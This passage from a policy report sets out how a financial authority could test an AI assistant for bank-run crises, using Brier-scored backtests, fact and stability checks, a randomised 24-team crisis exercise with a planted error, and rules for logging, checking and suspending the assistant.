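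Staff can also edit the file so that withdrawals stop on Thursday evening. An assistant that still predicts failure on Friday is probably repeating the real outcome from its training data. The best test cases may be the authority's own near misses, banks that almost failed without the public finding out, because no model has been trained on them. Staff would have to run those tests on a system cleared for confidential data.

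### Scoring the forecasts

A backtest produces probabilities, and the usual way to score them is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

Suppose 100 banks are under stress and ten of them suffer a run. Fifteen of the 100 have many uninsured deposits, and nine of the ten banks that suffer a run are in that group. The table compares three invented assistants.

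| Assistant | Forecast for the 15 banks | Forecast for the other 85 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| B | 60% | 1% | 0.046 |
| C | 99% | 1% | 0.069 |

For B, the calculation is (9 × 0.4² + 6 × 0.6² + 1 × 0.99² + 84 × 0.01²) / 100. Assistant A is perfectly calibrated, since 10% of the banks had runs, but it does not help officials identify those banks. B and C pick out the same 15 banks, but C scores worse because its forecasts are far too confident. An authority should therefore check both calibration and the Brier score, and compare the score with that of a forecaster who always gives the average rate.

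Even 100 cases leave a lot of doubt. Nine runs among 15 banks fit B's forecast of 60%, but are also consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 84%. Staff could collect more forecasts from routine questions, such as whether a bank's deposits will fall by more than 2% next week. Asking about 40 banks each week for ten weeks would give 400 answers, but one piece of bad news can affect all 40 banks at once, so the answers contain less information than 400 independent ones would. An assistant that scores well in quiet weeks may also forecast less well during a run.

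### Errors, rewording and missing facts

Facts and law are easier to score because someone can look up the answer. Staff could write 300 questions about old case files and current statutes, including some traps. In one, they could request a memo on using the systemic risk exception to keep a failing bank open under its old owners, which the law has ruled out since 2010. In another, they could put a repealed version of a statute in the file beside the current one.

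Even if an assistant gets a perfect test score, its memos still need checking, especially after a short test. An assistant that makes no mistakes in 100 questions could have a true error rate as high as 3%. At that rate, a memo with 40 factual claims has a 70% chance of containing at least one error. After 300 questions without a mistake, the highest plausible error rate is about 1%, which would give the same memo a 33% chance of containing an error.

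To test stability, staff would ask for a recommendation on each of 30 cases, then ask again in different words. They would also need to repeat the original wording, because a language model picks each word partly at random, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* explains, so its recommendation may change even if the wording stays the same. If the recommendation changes in four cases when staff repeat the question exactly and in 11 when they reword it, the rewording probably accounts for about seven of the 11 changes.

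The last of these tests is whether the assistant reports that an answer is missing from the file. Staff remove the page that contains a figure and then ask for the figure, or they leave Wednesday's deposits in the file and ask for Friday's. They should mix these with questions that the file does answer. Otherwise an assistant that always replies "I don't know" would get the best score, despite being useless in a crisis.

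Staff should set the pass marks before they see any results and repeat the tests whenever the vendor changes the model. A backup model needs its own tests. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found systematic differences between leading models that played through simulated nuclear crises.

### How authorities rehearse a crisis

None of these tests shows what tired officials do with the advice. Financial authorities already rehearse crises, and *The World Bank Crisis Simulation Exercise Handbook* (Lee, 2023) describes how. The World Bank prefers role-playing to tabletop exercises, so officials have to act on the scenario instead of only discussing it. Each team receives only part of the information. The Bank had run 39 exercises in 27 countries by December 2020.

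The players form several teams of about five to seven people, and each team plays one decision-maker, such as the central bank governor or the head of supervision. A control team plays everyone else, from journalists to failing banks, and sends out about 25 prepared messages over four to eight hours. The players react, usually writing 250 to 400 messages of their own by the end. All communication goes through email on a closed network, and players may not meet in person, so the organisers get the complete written record that an experimenter would want.

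Other exercises are much larger. Nearly 450 people took part in a Nordic-Baltic exercise in 2024, according to ERR News' *Nordic-Baltic financial authorities rehearse crisis scenario*. They took three fictitious banks from a shortage of cash through resolution and back to the market. The Financial Stability Institute's *Cross-border crisis simulation exercise in Northwest Africa* (2025) describes a February 2025 exercise in which authorities in the region rehearsed the failure of a fictitious cross-border banking group.

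No known financial exercise has given officials an AI adviser. The World Bank has used language-processing software, but only to analyse the messages from an exercise afterwards. The G7 finance ministers have agreed to hold tabletop exercises to rehearse the response to cyber attacks driven by advanced AI, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. The nearest precedent is *AgentBnB* (2025), a tabletop exercise for cyber security training in which players can consult an AI assistant while the software records how they use it.

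### An experiment with 24 teams

An authority could turn such an exercise into an experiment with 24 teams of five officials. Each team plays the finance ministry's staff in the same invented bank run and has four hours to write an options memo. The teams work in separate rooms without contact, and exercise controllers send them all the same messages. The organisers draw lots to divide the teams into three groups of eight.

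| Group | What the teams receive |
|---|---|
| No assistant | The case file and the incoming messages |
| Sound assistant | The same, plus an assistant whose main advice the organisers have checked |
| Flawed assistant | The same as the second group, but with one planted error in the advice |

The case file should contain what a team needs to spot the planted error. For instance, the assistant could present Wednesday's cash figure as Friday's, with both figures in the file. The organisers should also put two mistakes in the messages from banks, so they can compare how many errors each group catches.

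Timing the teams is simple, but counting their options is harder because an assistant can list a dozen in seconds. The organisers could count only those for which a team has estimated a cost and given a reason for or against. An editor should put all the memos into the same format, because an assistant's style could reveal which teams used it. Two assessors who don't know which teams had the assistant would then mark the written reasons. They would look for the main argument for the chosen option, the best argument against it, a source for each important figure, and the fact that would change the team's mind. They should not give marks for the choice of rescue itself, because the scenario has no known right answer.

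Lee gives a strong reason to be careful with this scoring. Officials who think an exercise is testing them tend to hide what they don't know, give textbook answers or wait for more information. In one World Bank exercise where the authorities wanted to test their new crisis manual, players insisted on checking every message against it. Lee prefers to call an exercise a game and considers it a breach of trust to judge the players afterwards. The authority can reduce the problem by publishing results only for whole groups and telling players beforehand that some material will be wrong, as it would be in a real crisis. That warning may make them more alert than usual, so the experiment could understate how often errors get through.

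### What so small a sample can detect

Suppose memo times typically vary by 40 minutes from team to team. With eight teams in each group, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the assistant saves about an hour. If it saves 20 minutes, the experiment will miss this about 85% of the time. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be a very weak reason to drop the assistant.

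The planted error gives a similarly rough estimate. If five of the eight teams catch it, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 25% to 92%. But even a test this small can reveal a serious failure. If none of the teams catch the error, the true rate is unlikely to be above 37%, which is low enough that an authority should not use the assistant without better checks.

This design also can't show automation bias, because no team gets the same error from a person. Testing for it would take a fourth group of eight teams that get the error in a colleague's memo. Even if six of those teams caught it and only two of the teams with the flawed assistant did, a gap that large would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

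Adding participants to an exercise doesn't necessarily add independent observations. The 450 participants in the Nordic-Baltic exercise would make 90 teams of five, but they all took part in the same crisis, where one authority's mistake affects the others, so the exercise is statistically closer to one observation than to 90.

The experiment needs fewer teams if each team plays twice, once with the assistant and once without. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) used a similar design in a classroom experiment on ordering stock. Every participant played three games, each with a different form of computer help, in random order, and the software recorded each decision and its time. If 16 teams of officials each played two scenarios this way, the smallest time saving the experiment could reliably detect might fall from 60 minutes to about 30. This assumes that teams that are slow in one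 scenario tend to be slow in the other.

The authority would need two equally hard scenarios. The planted error should come in the last round, because a team that has just found one will look for more. How people use advice may also change with practice. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

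### What the published guidance leaves out

Two documents come closest to telling an authority how to manage an assistant. BIS's *Governance of AI adoption in central banks* (2025) comes from risk managers at seven central banks in the Americas, including those of Brazil, Canada and the United States. It recommends ten actions:

1. Set up an AI committee with members from different fields.
2. Define principles for responsible use.
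3. Adopt an AI framework and update existing guidance.
4. Keep an inventory of AI tools.
5. Map the tools and the people they affect.
6. Assess risks and controls in detail.
7. Monitor the tools regularly.
8. Report anomalies and incidents.
9. Train staff.
10. Keep reviewing the framework.

The CRAFT principles, written by three researchers at Stellenbosch University in July 2026, are shorter and apply to policymaking in general. The letters stand for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. Both documents offer reasoned advice, but neither is based on experiments that measured whether that advice improves decisions.

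| Question | BIS | CRAFT | What a crisis adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | A senior committee oversees AI use | A named person answers for each decision | Who decides when the committee can't meet in time |
| How much checking? | An expert reviews every output as a draft | Staff verify information against original sources | What to check first when there is time for only part of it |
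| Which uses are allowed? | No critical use until the tool is well calibrated | The institution decides what the model is for | What counts as calibrated when there are so few cases |
| What if the tool fails? | Update business continuity plans | Keep the capacity to work without it | How fast staff must switch |
| What should the public know? | Label work that used AI | Disclose more when AI shaped the substance | Whether disclosure can wait until the run is over |

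Most of the ten actions are tasks for calm times, and an authority that skips them will have trouble later. Without an inventory, for example, the people writing the memo may not know which tools the figures came from. But a committee that receives incident reports can't help much if the incident happens at 4 p.m. on a Sunday. The BIS comes closest to addressing a crisis in its list of prohibited practices, which includes publishing AI-generated documents without proper review "due to urgency". The rule is sensible, but to follow it the authority needs expert reviewers on duty all weekend.

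The CRAFT principle of fairness, which is easy to forget during a run, involves checking who is missing from the model's material. Venture capitalists with deposits at SVB made themselves heard within hours, but borrowers who might lose their credit lines may barely appear in the documents an assistant reads. One line in the memo could name the groups that the sources don't cover.

### Rules for the day itself

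An authority could put its rules for using the assistant on one page and practise them in the exercise. Where the guidance has gaps, the rules in this report are based on argument, and the authority would need to adjust them after each rehearsal.

Only a few named people, such as two drafters, a data analyst and a lawyer, should put questions to the assistant, and others can pass questions to them. This limits who can see confidential figures and prevents officials from getting different answers to the same question. The minister may want to query it directly, and refusing may be unrealistic, but that conversation should go through the same system and into the same log.

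For each exchange, the system should automatically save the time, the user, the model version, the question, the documents supplied and the full answer. Staff should have to record by hand only whether the answer went into the memo and who checked it. If they have to write more than that, they will probably stop filling in the log by the evening. The log also helps meet the legal duty to keep records.

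One official who isn't drafting the memo should have the power to set the assistant aside without calling a meeting. The triggers should be specific. For example, a checker could compare 40 of the assistant's figures with their sources during the day, which takes about 48 minutes at the pace of the Federal Reserve's analysts, and stop its use for figures after the third error. If the assistant's usual error rate is 2%, this rule would stop it needlessly about 5% of the time. If the rate has risen to 10%, the rule would stop it 78% of the time, compared with 61% if the checker compared only 20 figures and stopped after the second error.

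Other triggers for stopping don't require a calculation. Staff should stop using the assistant if the vendor has changed the model without notice, if they suspect a leak or think a document may contain hidden instructions, or if someone wants to use it for a task that the authority never tested. They can stop using it for one task and keep it for another, since an assistant that gets figures wrong may still be able to compare two versions of the press statement.

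The assistant may also stop working. Global News reports that 69% of respondents to a survey of the financial sector from late 2025 and early 2026 relied on OpenAI, so one outage could affect banks and their supervisors at the same time. Every half hour, someone should save the checked figures and the current draft as ordinary files on the authority's own computers. If the assistant fails, staff can switch to a tested backup model or, if none is available, continue by hand with templates prepared in advance.

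The experiment can show how long it takes to write the memo without an assistant, because eight of the teams will have done so. Suppose the slowest of them needed three and a half hours. If the announcement is due at 6:30 p.m. and the agencies need an hour to approve the text, staff who have lost the assistant and have no usable draft must start writing it themselves by 2 p.m. The organisers should switch the assistant off without warning halfway through a later exercise, to see whether staff notice the time and start writing.
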